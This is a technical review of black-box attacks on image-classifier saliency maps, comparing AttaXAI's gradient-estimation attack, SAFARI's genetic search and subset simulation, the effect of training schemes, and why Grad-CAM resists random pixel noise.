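NES is also wasteful with the replies. A 224 × 224 map contains 50,176 numbers, and the attacker reduces them to a single loss. For some maps there is a much cheaper method, at least on paper. Suppose the system returned the full input gradient, with its signs and a separate value for each colour channel. The gradient of the map term $\|g(\hat x) - g(x_t)\|^2$ would then be

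$$2H\,\big(g(\hat x) - g(x_t)\big)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the class score. Multiplying $H$ by a direction gives the rate at which the gradient map changes along that direction. The attacker could measure this with two queries, one slightly forwards along $g(\hat x) - g(x_t)$ and one slightly backwards. In a smooth network, two queries would do the work of hundreds of thousands.

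This shortcut needs more information than AttaXAI's attacker has, because AttaXAI's maps combine the colour channels into one number per pixel. It also requires $H$ to be symmetric, which is true for the derivatives of a single function but not in general for maps from methods such as LRP. Still, the shortcut means that the dimension argument applies to attackers who look only at the loss, not to every black-box attacker. Pesce and colleagues also avoid the long search, with a one-step attack that uses the explanations for the other classes, but they aim for any large change in the map rather than a chosen one.

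### How many queries do attacks on classifiers take?

Ilyas and colleagues provide the closest comparison, because they also used NES on ImageNet photographs. They attacked a network called Inception-v3 and tried to make it assign a randomly chosen wrong class to each image, without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05. They tested three kinds of feedback:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
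|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The first two rows cover 1,000 images each and the last covers 100.

Inception-v3 takes 299 × 299 images, which have 268,203 pixel values. Ilyas and colleagues note that testing every value separately would take 536,406 queries for one gradient. Their median attack with full probabilities used 11,550 queries, about 2% of that number. At 50 queries (25 pairs) per gradient estimate, that is enough for 231 steps, which together equal about 2% of one exact step by the pessimistic calculation. Yet nearly all the attacks succeeded, so the number of pixel values is a poor guide to how many queries it takes to fool this classifier.

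Ilyas and colleagues report that an older attack on CIFAR-10 also needed many queries. It took 17,000 on average and succeeded 70% of the time, on images with 87 times fewer values. That attack used a different search method, so the comparison is rough.

The amount of feedback made a much larger difference. The median attack took 234 times as many queries when the model returned only the top class as when it returned all the probabilities. Ilyas and colleagues had to calculate a substitute for the missing probability by submitting 50 noisy versions of an image and checking how often the target class came out on top.

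A targeted map attack is probably harder than any of these with the same kind of feedback. It has to bring thousands of map values close to chosen ones while keeping the class scores unchanged, whereas a classifier attack succeeds as soon as one class score overtakes the others, and many different images meet that condition.

The price of the queries may not be much of an obstacle. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image filter that charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, 50,000 queries would cost about $114. But the filter returned only a probability, and a service that also calculated a saliency map would presumably charge more. The service might also block an account that submitted the same picture 50,000 times with slightly different noise.

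### What did AttaXAI achieve with 50,000 queries?

Vitrack Tamam and colleagues tested AttaXAI on two networks for ImageNet (VGG16 and Inception-v3) and two for CIFAR-100 (VGG16 and MobileNet). They attacked five pixel-level methods: the input gradient, gradient × input, guided backpropagation, LRP and DeepLIFT. For each combination of network, dataset and method, they drew 100 random pairs of images and tried to give the first image the explanation map of the second. They did not test Grad-CAM or LIME.

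The predicted class stayed the same in every attack. The maps moved closer to their targets, and the images moved further from the originals. Both errors in this table are mean squared errors:

| Network and dataset | Map error at 10,000 queries | Map error at 50,000 | Image error at 10,000 | Image error at 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.010 | 0.033 |
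| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.010 | about 0.033 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.010 | 0.034 |

(The final image error for Inception-v3 appears in print as 3.3 × 10⁻⁷. This must be a misprint, since the error was already 0.027 at 40,000 queries.)

Between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, the map error fell by a quarter to a third, while the image error more than tripled. In many runs the map error levelled off after roughly 25,000 queries. On ImageNet with VGG16, the last 20,000 queries reduced the map error by 12% but increased the image error by 50%, which looks unhelpful for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. The shrinking learning rate may explain part of the levelling off. With 50 copies per round, for example, it would fall to 61% of its starting value after 25,000 queries and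 to 37% after 50,000.

Vitrack Tamam and colleagues set the budget of 50,000 queries in advance. They didn't define how close a map had to be to the target for an attack to count as successful, so there is no median number of queries to success, as there is for classifier attacks. An attacker who accepted a rougher match could stop earlier.

The image errors are almost the same at every stage for all four combinations of network and dataset, and after the first 10,000 queries they grow by a fairly steady amount per query. A random walk's average squared distance from its start also grows in proportion to the number of steps, so I suspect that most of the change to the images is leftover estimation noise, as the dimension argument predicts. I can't confirm this from the averages alone.

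Whether people would see that noise depends on the scale of the pixel values, which the paper doesn't specify. A mean squared error of 0.033 means a typical change of about 0.18 per value. If values run from 0 to 1, that is 18% of the range and plainly visible. If Vitrack Tamam and colleagues measured the error after the usual ImageNet preprocessing, which divides the values by about 0.23, the change is closer to 4% of the range. The smaller figure fits better with their description of the perturbation as barely noticeable.

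From 10,000 queries on, the map error fell at about the same rate on CIFAR-100 as on ImageNet. If the dimension argument is right, the search should finish much sooner on CIFAR-100, because its images have 3,072 values, 49 times fewer than a 224 × 224 image.

The choice of loss weights may have hindered the search. For CIFAR-100, Vitrack Tamam and colleagues weighted the map term by $\alpha = 10^7$ and the score term by $\beta = 10^6$. They say they followed Dombrowski and colleagues, who used $10^7$ and $10^2$ in an attack on LRP with the similar CIFAR-10 images. The score term was therefore weighted 10,000 times more heavily in AttaXAI. If the reported errors are the ones used in the loss, then after 10,000 queries on VGG16, the map contributed 11 to the CIFAR-100 loss and the scores contributed 360. On ImageNet, the map contributed 120 and the scores 10. On the small images, the search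 could therefore lower its loss much more by stabilizing the scores than by improving the map.

### Does an error of 10⁻¹⁰ mean that the maps match?

A map error means little unless we know the scale of the maps, which Vitrack Tamam and colleagues don't state. AttaXAI's maps probably summed to one, because its ImageNet weights are the same as those of Dombrowski and colleagues, who scaled every map that way. On maps of another scale, those weights would balance the loss terms very differently.

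On that scale, the final map error for VGG16 on ImageNet is about twice the square of the average cell (4 × 10⁻¹⁰). The final errors on CIFAR-100 are about equal to the square, so errors of this size don't prove a close match.

They don't rule one out either. If two maps have the same average and the same standard deviation $s$, then

$$\text{MSE} = 2s^2\,(1 - \text{PCC})$$

For a given error, the correlation therefore depends on how uneven the maps are. This is what the VGG16 errors on ImageNet would mean for maps of different unevenness:

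| Standard deviation ÷ average | PCC at 10,000 queries | PCC at 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Huang and colleagues use a rule of thumb that treats the altered map and the target as inconsistent at a PCC of 0.36 and consistent at 0.75. The same published error could come from a failed attack or a successful one. The error before the attack would help show which, but the published averages begin at 10,000 queries, and the appendix plots the error against the number of rounds without giving a starting value.

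The averages may also hide differences between explanation methods. On ImageNet with VGG16, Vitrack Tamam and colleagues found guided backpropagation about ten times more robust than the other four methods, meaning its map error was about ten times as large. If the average weights all five methods equally, guided backpropagation accounts for 71% of it, and the error for the others is only about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. That error would correspond to a PCC of 0.84 if a map's standard deviation is 1.5 times its mean. The attack may well have worked on the other four methods and done badly on guided backpropagation.

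Comparing methods by this error is risky, though, because more uneven maps have a larger error at the same PCC. Guided backpropagation might look robust partly because its maps are more concentrated. The ranking also changed with the network. The input gradient was the easiest method to attack in every experiment, but guided backpropagation was the hardest on VGG16 and MobileNet and among the easiest on Inception-v3. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues nevertheless conclude that guided backpropagation is the most robust method.

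They also publish example images in which the altered map and the target look essentially identical. These images are the best evidence that targeted map attacks can work with queries alone, but they cover only a small sample of the pairs, and they report that a smaller error didn't always look more convincing. The PCC for every pair would show how typical the examples are.

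## How does SAFARI's genetic search work, and what does it cost?

SAFARI uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered images and recombines the good ones without estimating a gradient. AttaXAI instead moves a single image in small steps, estimating a gradient each time. In its standard setting, SAFARI scores 1,000 images in each of 500 rounds, for a total of 500,000 queries per original image. This is ten times AttaXAI's query budget.

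Huang and colleagues could run 500,000 images through the search because they built SAFARI to measure robustness and used their own networks and graphics processor. An attacker would have to send all those images to someone else's server.

### Breeding an altered image

The search starts with 1,000 copies of the original image, each with different random noise that stays within the radius $r$. Every round then has four steps:

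1. Submit each copy, and use the returned class scores and map to calculate its fitness, a number for how well it serves the attack.
2. Select parents at random, giving fitter copies a better chance.
3. Cross each pair of parents by exchanging a random half of their pixel values, which produces two children.
4. Mutate the children by changing some of their values at random, without leaving the radius.

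Parents and children together make up the next population. The chance of selecting copy $i$ is its share of the total fitness:

$$p_i = \frac{\mathcal{F}_i}{\sum_j \mathcal{F}_j}$$

Crossover gives some children, by chance, a combination of pixel changes that does better than either parent, and selection favours those children in the next round. If every pixel change contributes separately to the effect on the map, crossover doesn't improve the average copy, because children do about as well on average as their parents.

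### Fitness for the two kinds of attack

In a prediction-preserving attack, the fitness of a copy $x'$ is

$$\mathcal{F} = I_c \, D\big(g(x), g(x')\big), \qquad D = \frac{1}{\text{PCC}}$$

where $I_c$ is 1 if the class is unchanged and −1 if it has changed. A copy whose map has a PCC of 0.5 with the original map gets a fitness of 2, and a copy with a PCC of 0.1 gets 10, so the search selects it five times as often. If the second copy had also changed the class, its fitness would be −10, which is worse than the 1 that an unaltered image gets.

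Because fitness is 1/PCC, a copy with a correlation close to zero can supply a large share of the parents, and the population could quickly lose its variety. Suppose 999 copies have a PCC of 0.1 and one has a PCC of 0.0001. That one has a fitness of 10,000, against 9,990 for all the others together, so it supplies about half of the parents.

An explanation-preserving attack must change the predicted class, which random noise hardly ever does, so the search has two stages. In the first, the fitness is the margin $J$, the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the original class. Once more than half of the population is misclassified, the fitness switches to $-I_c/D$, which equals the PCC for misclassified copies and minus the PCC for the rest. The second stage therefore searches for a misclassified image whose map is as close as possible to the original map.

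The program can't use the selection formula exactly as written, because the formula favors the wrong copies when margins are negative, as they all are early in the first stage. If two copies have margins of −0.9 and −0.1, the formula selects the −0.9 copy 90% of the time, although it is much further from changing class. The program presumably shifts or ranks the margins before applying the formula, since the search does find misclassified images.

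### Is the whole budget necessary?

Huang and colleagues found that SAFARI's genetic search largely converged after 300 rounds and that populations above 500 added little. Combining these settings would probably be enough, though this is an extrapolation, since they varied one setting at a time and tested a handful of images, all with gradient × input. The combination would still take 150,000 queries, three times AttaXAI's limit. The attacker could save some queries by storing the results for parents that survive into the next round.

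SAFARI keeps searching for the worst map it can find, but an attacker could stop as soon as the map looked different enough, for example when the PCC fell below 0.4. So none of these numbers measures what a successful attack requires.

The time an evaluator needs for a search depends mostly on the explanation method. The published times for batches of 1,000 CelebA images imply that computing the maps for one full search takes about 31 seconds with gradient × input and more than four days with LIME.

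The images were also small. The main experiments used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CelebA:

| Dataset | Image size | Pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32 × 32, grey | 1,024 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 |
| CelebA | 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 |

Huang and colleagues also tested 20 ImageNet photographs on a large network, Wide ResNet-50-2. Each 224 × 224 colour photograph has 12 times as many values as a CelebA picture and 147 times as many as a digit image. The prediction-preserving attack still worked on these larger pictures, reducing the average PCC to 0.16 for gradient × input and 0.19 for integrated gradients. The explanation-preserving attack did worse. For gradient × input, the best maps it found had an average PCC of only 0.46 with the originals, below the 0.6 that Huang and colleagues require to call two maps consistent.

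### How much better is it than random sampling?

Huang and colleagues compared the genetic search with plain random sampling, which just adds noise 500,000 times and keeps the worst result. Both methods had the same budget, and the results are averages over 100 images. Here they measured the change in the map by mean squared error:

| Dataset | Genetic search | Random sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
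| MNIST | 1.549 | 0.271 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.436 | 0.589 | 72 |
| CelebA | 3.204 | 0.013 | 246 |

The advantage grows with image size, which fits the dimension argument, although the networks and pictures also differ. The genetic search also scored between 2 and 18 times as high as random sampling on two measures it was not set to maximise: the largest distance between the two maps, and the largest change in the map relative to the change in the image.

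If the maps had non-negative values that summed to one, the error between two MNIST maps could be at most 2/1,024, or about 0.002. An error of 1.5 therefore means that Huang and colleagues scaled their maps differently from Dombrowski and colleagues. On an unscaled map, a perturbation that doubled every value would produce a large error without changing which pixels look important. Huang and colleagues' later runs used PCC, which ignores such changes, and the search still scrambled the pattern, lowering the average correlation to between 0.02 and 0.08 on ordinary models.

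Random sampling is also a weak baseline. The comparison includes neither an NES attack nor a white-box attack, so it doesn't show how close the genetic search gets to the worst possible map. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a genetic algorithm can't guarantee a global optimum.

### Estimating how often random noise changes the map

SAFARI's second tool estimates a probability. If someone adds uniform random noise within the radius, how likely is it that the class stays the same but the PCC falls below 0.4? For a probability of one in a billion, plain sampling would need billions of images to see it happen even a few times. Subset simulation, a technique from reliability engineering, replaces this one rare event with a chain of more common ones:

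$$P(F) = P(F_1)\, P(F_2 \mid F_1) \cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

Suppose an evaluator uses 1,000 samples per level. They add random noise to 1,000 copies of the input and sort them by PCC. If the lowest 100 are below 0.90, the probability of a PCC below 0.90 is about 0.1. The evaluator duplicates those 100 until there are 1,000 samples again, then takes each one on a random walk of small changes, rejecting any step that would bring the PCC back above 0.90 or change the class. This produces 1,000 fairly fresh samples, all below 0.90, which the evaluator sorts again.

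| Level | PCC below | Share of samples | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 10% | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 30% | 0.00003 |

The final probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000. Five thousand plain samples would probably have contained no such case.

*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) explains that if the thresholds are too strict, each level becomes a rare-event problem of its own, and if they are too loose, the chain needs too many levels. The usual compromise is to set each threshold so that a tenth of the samples pass. The number of samples then grows with the logarithm of $1/P$, according to *SCARCE* (2026), whereas in plain sampling it grows with $1/P$.

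### Are the savings as large as they look?

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods at the same estimation error. If $p_i$ is the share of samples that pass level $i$ and $N$ is the number of samples per level, the squared relative error is about

$$\delta^2 \approx \sum_i \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i N}$$

In the invented example, this gives $\delta^2 = 0.038$, a relative error of about 20%. Plain sampling would need roughly $1/(P\delta^2)$, or 870,000 samples, to reach the same accuracy, compared with the 5,000 that subset simulation used.

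But that count leaves out the random walks. In SAFARI's standard setting, each copy takes 250 steps per level, and every step requires a new map. Four levels of walks with 1,000 copies require a million maps, so plain sampling would need slightly fewer in this example.

The published results need the same correction. The reported counts are all multiples of 2,500, evidently the number of samples per level. The fourth column below adds the steps in the walks, assuming 250 per walk. $\ln P$ is the natural logarithm of the probability, so −12.25 means about 5 in a million.

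| Dataset and attack | $\ln P$ | Subset simulation, as reported | With the walks | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, prediction-preserving | −12.25 | 15,000 | 3.1 million | 11 million |
| CIFAR-10, prediction-preserving | −0.79 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| CelebA, prediction-preserving | −31.43 | 35,000 | 8.1 million | 9 × 10¹⁴ |
| MNIST, explanation-preserving | −24.63 | 27,500 | 6.3 million | 1 × 10¹² |
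| CIFAR-10, explanation-preserving | −33.54 | 40,000 | 9.4 million | 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| CelebA, explanation-preserving | −70.71 | 80,000 | 19 million | 5 × 10³¹ |

For prediction-preserving cases on MNIST, the advantage shrinks from a factor of about 750 to less than 4. For the rarest events it is still enormous. (Nobody ran 10³¹ samples, of course. The last column follows from the error formula.)

The formula also gives an optimistic estimate for subset simulation. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) points out that a random walk produces samples that depend on each other, and such samples carry less information than independent ones. Huang and colleagues assume that the dependence becomes negligible if the walks are long enough. They also note that the walks get stuck more often in high dimensions, which leaves many repeated samples.

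SAFARI checked some of its estimates against 100 million plain samples per image, and the results agreed closely. This check works down to a $\ln P$ of about −17 or −18, where 100 million samples would contain only a few hits. Estimates of −30 or −70 are far too low for plain sampling to confirm.

### Are misleading inputs really rare?

Huang and colleagues say that perturbations that keep the class but give an inconsistent map are normally rare, and most of their estimates support this. The exception is CIFAR-10, where a $\ln P$ of −0.79 means that 45% of random perturbations did both. Yet in their experiments on training, the ordinary CIFAR-10 model has a $\ln P$ of −18.63, or about 8 in a billion.

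The −0.79 doesn't look like a misprint, because it fits the rest of its row. At a probability of 45%, subset simulation needs only one level and becomes plain sampling, which is why both methods used 2,500 samples. The reported error is also close to what the formula gives for 45%. The equal sample counts do, however, contradict the caption's statement that subset simulation needed fewer samples in all six cases.

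The choice of images alone could explain the gap between the two results, because the sample counts come from ten images and the training experiments from 100. SAFARI stops when $\ln P$ reaches −100 and records that value, so a few very stable images can greatly lower an average. In an extreme case, if 18 of the 100 images had hit this floor and the other 82 had a $\ln P$ of −0.79, the average would be −18.6. Ten images chosen at random from that set would miss all the stable ones about one time in seven.

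The explanation method is another possible cause, since Huang and colleagues don't name the one they used to compare sample counts. But none of their printed CIFAR-10 results for a named method comes close to 45%. Across four networks, gradient × input ranges from −20.32 to −8.48 and integrated gradients from −53.48 to −28.69. The highest value for any gradient-based method is −4.31, for Grad-CAM on one network, and even LIME and SHAP (a related method that also switches regions on and off) stay below −3.5. Huang and colleagues also tested guided backpropagation and an older method, deconvolution, on CIFAR-10, but plotted those results without printing the values. They describe deconvolution as vulnerable, so it could still be the unnamed method.

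Different training is unlikely to explain the gap, because every other training scheme tested on CIFAR-10 made inconsistent maps even rarer. A method that was more fragile on every dataset wouldn't fit well either, because on MNIST and CelebA the results from the comparison of sample counts are lower than those from the training experiments, by about 8 and 10 respectively. The main remaining explanations are the choice of images and an unnamed method, and the published numbers aren't enough to distinguish between them.

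This uncertainty affects the estimated number of queries, because an attacker who only wants a different map could add random noise until one appears. At a 45% chance per try, this takes about two queries. The ordinary MNIST model has a $\ln P$ of −3.87 in the training experiments, which means about 48 queries for a typical digit. For gradient × input on ImageNet photographs, the average of −4.6 means about 100. These are typical values, not true averages, because averaging logarithms gives less weight to the images that need the most queries. The MNIST number is also hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues give the radius as 0.3 in their text and 0.1 in their list of models. Even so, some untargeted attacks on pixel-level maps could succeed with a tiny fraction of the queries SAFARI uses.

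A guided search can find maps that random noise would almost never produce. On one CelebA model, subset simulation reached its lower limit on every image, which corresponds to a probability below 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, but the genetic search still found maps with an average PCC of 0.09.

### What does training change?

That CelebA model came from a comparison of training schemes. Huang and colleagues tried penalising large input gradients, large second derivatives (the curvature of the loss), or both. They also tried adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to raise its loss.

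Curvature matters because it limits how fast the gradient can change. If $K$ is the largest curvature of the loss $\ell$ within the radius, then

$$\|\nabla \ell(x') - \nabla \ell(x)\| \le K r$$

A gradient map of a nearly flat loss therefore can't move far. This table compares ordinary training with the two schemes that helped most when used alone. The PCC is the lowest that the genetic search found while the class stayed the same, averaged over 100 images:

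| Dataset | Training | Worst PCC | $\ln P$ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.06 | −3.87 | 99.1% |
| MNIST | Curvature penalty | 0.17 | −21.27 | 98.9% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 0.21 | −28.67 | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.02 | −18.63 | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Curvature penalty | 0.08 | −99.20 | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.25 | −100 | 70.3% |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 0.08 | −21.58 | 91.7% |
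| CelebA | Curvature penalty | 0.09 | −100 | 90.4% |
| CelebA | Adversarial | 0.55 | −100 | 78.9% |

Adversarial training on CelebA was the only case where the worst maps scored above 0.4 on average, the threshold below which a map counts as inconsistent. It lowered accuracy by almost 13 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by more than 17 points, and the search could still make the maps inconsistent. On MNIST it lowered accuracy very little, but MNIST is an easy dataset.

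The curvature penalty made random noise much less likely to change the map, but it hardly affected the worst case on CelebA. That model might satisfy someone worried about scanner noise, but it shouldn't satisfy someone worried about an attacker.

Penalising only the gradient slightly lowered the worst PCC on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. This may be because PCC measures a map's pattern and not its magnitude. When the gradient is already small, even a small absolute change can completely rearrange its pattern.

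Adversarial training affected explanation-preserving attacks differently. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, it made misclassified images very hard to find, but the best ones' maps still had a PCC of about 0.8 with the original map, down from about 0.85. On MNIST, the PCC fell from 0.93 to 0.59.

Adversarial training on images also often produces features that people find easier to interpret, according to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025). With other types of data, it can make explanations less faithful to the model.

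### Is the network at fault, or the explanation method?

Huang and colleagues' ranking suggests that robustness depends partly on the explanation method, although they conclude that fragile explanations come from the network's curvature rather than the method, and that the best remedy is to train a better network. On 100 MNIST images, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients held up best against prediction-preserving attacks, while guided backpropagation and gradient × input did worst. Integrated gradients also had the highest worst-case PCC on all four CIFAR-10 networks. They attribute this to averaging, which smooths out abrupt changes in the gradient.

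The result for guided backpropagation contradicts Vitrack Tamam and colleagues, who called it the most robust of their five methods. The type of attack may explain the difference, since AttaXAI's was targeted and SAFARI's was not, and a method can resist targeted attacks but be vulnerable to untargeted ones. "Most robust" is also a relative term here. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients had a worst-case PCC between 0.04 and 0.12, so its maps also ended up nearly unrelated to the originals.

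Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* to robustness tests that largely ignore differences in the model's outputs. To expose weaknesses in the explanation method instead of the classifier, they propose a stricter definition of similar inputs, a generative network to produce them, and a new metric. Their objection applies to SAFARI's prediction-preserving search, which checks only that the top class stays the same. If the network's confidence drops sharply, a faithful explanation may well have to change, but SAFARI would count that change as a failure of robustness. Also requiring the class scores to stay close, as AttaXAI does, would make the test fairer to the explanation method and harder for the attacker.

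## Why does a pixel change that moves a gradient map hardly move Grad-CAM?

A gradient map is a list of derivatives, and derivatives can change a lot even when the class score barely does. Grad-CAM also uses derivatives, but it averages them and uses the averages only as weights on the patterns the network has detected in the image. Random pixel noise therefore disturbs it much less. This protection is limited, because an attacker can choose pixel changes that aren't random.

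### Why gradient maps turn so easily

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the new class score and the new gradient are approximately

$$f_k(x+\delta) \approx f_k(x) + \nabla f_k(x)\cdot\delta$$

$$\nabla f_k(x+\delta) \approx \nabla f_k(x) + H\delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score. If $\delta$ is at right angles to the gradient, the score stays the same to first order. The gradient still changes by $H\delta$, which is large if the score curves sharply in that direction.

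Suppose a classifier takes two pixels as input and outputs the score $f = x_1 + 50x_2^2$. At $x_2 = 0$ the gradient is (1, 0), so the first pixel gets all the importance in the gradient map. Raising $x_2$ to 0.02 adds only 0.02 to the score, but the gradient becomes (1, 2), and the second pixel looks twice as important as the first. The attacker can cancel the change in score by lowering $x_1$ by 0.02, which has no effect on the map.

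Dombrowski and colleagues describe this geometrically. All the images with the same class score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. An attacker who moves along the surface keeps the score constant, while the gradient turns as the surface bends. Their main theorem limits how far it can turn. Let $h$ be the gradient scaled to length one, and let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby images on the surface. Then

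$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, $d$ is the distance between the images along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem applies to networks with smooth units, and $\beta$ sets how abruptly those units bend. As $\beta$ grows, the units approach ReLUs, whose gradients can jump, and the limit disappears.

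The evidence that an attack on a highly curved network will succeed comes from the experiments, not the theorem. Dombrowski and colleagues ran their targeted map attack on VGG16, using 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The altered maps closely resembled their targets on all three usual similarity measures. Every image kept its class, and the list of class probabilities typically moved by a distance of only about 0.001. The attack on the input gradient gave comparable results on three other networks.

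Curvature may not explain all six results. The theorem covers only gradient maps, but LRP maps moved too, even though LRP's rules don't explicitly involve second derivatives. Dombrowski and colleagues expect similar theory to hold for LRP but haven't proved it, and they did not test Grad-CAM.

They also found that computing the map with smooth units, at a $\beta$ of about 1, largely recovered the original map from a manipulated image. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, had the same effect. Both remained harder to attack even when the attacker targeted the smoothed map directly. Grad-CAM also averages gradients, but across positions in one image instead of across noisy copies.

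### How Grad-CAM turns gradients into a heat map

A convolutional network converts a picture into a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each one gives the strength of a learned pattern, such as fur or a wheel rim, at each position. For a 224 × 224 picture, the last stack in the widely used network ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells. Grad-CAM works on such a stack as follows:

1. Calculate the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
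2. Average these derivatives over each feature map, which gives one weight per map.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add them all up, which leaves a single grid.
4. Replace negative cells with zero.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture.

If $A^m_{ij}$ is cell $(i,j)$ of feature map $m$ and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid, the first four steps are

$$w_m = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial A^m_{ij}}, \qquad G_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_m w_m A^m_{ij}\Big)$$

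According to *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024), the averaged gradients let Grad-CAM avoid the changes to the network's architecture that its predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), required. The fourth step keeps only the regions that count in favour of the class.

A small example has two feature maps on a 2 × 2 grid. The first responds to ears and the second to grass:

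| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear map | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass map | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Derivatives of "dog" score, ear map | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Derivatives of "dog" score, grass map | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The weights are the averages of the last two rows, 0.5 and −0.2. The weighted sum is (2, 0.5, −0.4, −0.6), and setting the negative values to zero gives (2, 0.5, 0, 0). The map is hottest in the top left corner, where the ear is.

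Suppose a perturbation flips the largest derivative from 0.8 to −0.8 and leaves the feature maps alone. That would change a gradient map dramatically, but in Grad-CAM it lowers the ear weight from 0.5 to 0.1. The result, (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0), is the same pattern at a fifth of the strength, so its PCC with the original is 1. With thousands of feature maps, changing the weights can alter the pattern as well, but each weight still depends on an average rather than on any single derivative.

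In many networks the weights can't change at all. ResNets, for example, average each feature map over its cells and then compute a weighted sum of the averages:

$$f_k = b + \sum_m v_m \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^m_{ij}$$

The derivative with respect to any cell of feature map $m$ is $v_m/Z$ for every image. If Grad-CAM uses the raw class score and the feature maps that feed into this average, its weights are constants. The curvature that changes gradient maps then has no effect on Grad-CAM's weights, so an attacker has to change the feature maps.

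The same formula limits what a prediction-preserving attack can do. Before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, the 49 cells add up to exactly $f_k - b$. An attacker who keeps the raw score constant can therefore move importance between cells but can't change this total. An attacker who only has to keep the top class can also change the total, because the score can fall as long as it stays the highest.

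### What happens to noise on a 7 × 7 grid?

Grad-CAM stretches a 7 × 7 grid over the picture, so each of the grid's 49 numbers covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels. Most programs blend neighbouring blocks, which makes the map look smooth but adds no independent numbers. A gradient map of the same picture has 50,176 numbers.

A crude model of the network shows how this affects pixel noise. Suppose each cell is the average brightness of its block of 1,024 pixels, and each pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, independently goes up or down by 8 at random. Averaging $n$ independent values divides their standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so the noise in a cell has a standard deviation of 8/32, or 0.25.

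If the picture consists of 49 evenly coloured blocks whose brightness has the same standard deviation as the noise, 8, the PCC between the original and noisy pictures is 0.71 when calculated pixel by pixel and 0.9995 after averaging the pixels within each block.

A network isn't an averaging filter, though. Many of its units respond to edges and textures, which means they add some pixels and subtract others, and a cell in the last layer can depend on pixels far outside its own block. Near a given image, the change in a cell is roughly a weighted sum of the pixel changes:

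$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \delta_i$$

Suppose no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$ and all the weights $a_i$ have the same magnitude $a$. Random signs typically change the cell by $\varepsilon a\sqrt{n}$. An attacker who matches the sign of every $\delta_i$ to that of $a_i$ changes it by $\varepsilon a n$, which is $\sqrt{n}$ times as much. For one block of 1,024 pixels, this factor is 32, which exactly cancels the shrinkage from averaging. If the cell depended equally on all 150,528 values of a colour image, the factor would be 388.

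The averaging argument applies only to independent noise, and an optimised perturbation is not independent. The argument also does not apply to a coordinated change across many pixels, which is one reason to try larger shapes such as the circles that Williams and colleagues add to an image.

Training is another likely reason that random noise affects gradient maps so much more than Grad-CAM, since averaging doesn't fully explain the difference. Ordinary training trains a network to give the same answer for slightly different pictures of the same thing. The last feature maps feed almost directly into that answer, so they probably become fairly stable too. The derivatives are not trained to be stable in this way.

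### Why random candidates are hard to rank

A black-box search needs some candidates to score better than others. If every randomly perturbed image has nearly the same Grad-CAM map, the scores differ little, and the attacker has little information about which perturbations are better. How much this hinders the attack depends on the search method and on the precision of the maps the system returns.

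SAFARI's genetic algorithm selects parents with probability proportional to 1/PCC. Two candidates with PCCs of 0.9995 and 0.9990 have fitness values of 1.0005 and 1.0010, so the second gets only 50.01% of the selections between them, even though it moved the map twice as far. Ranking the candidates and keeping the better half would make much better use of this small difference. NES with paired copies can also use it, because only the direction of the estimated gradient matters.

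Rounding is harder to overcome. If the service returns the map as an ordinary picture with 256 levels, changes of less than one level often vanish. In the brightness example, where the typical change is 0.25, about a fifth of the cells would move by one level and the rest would stay the same. The attacker could search with stronger noise, but this would make the gradient estimate less local.

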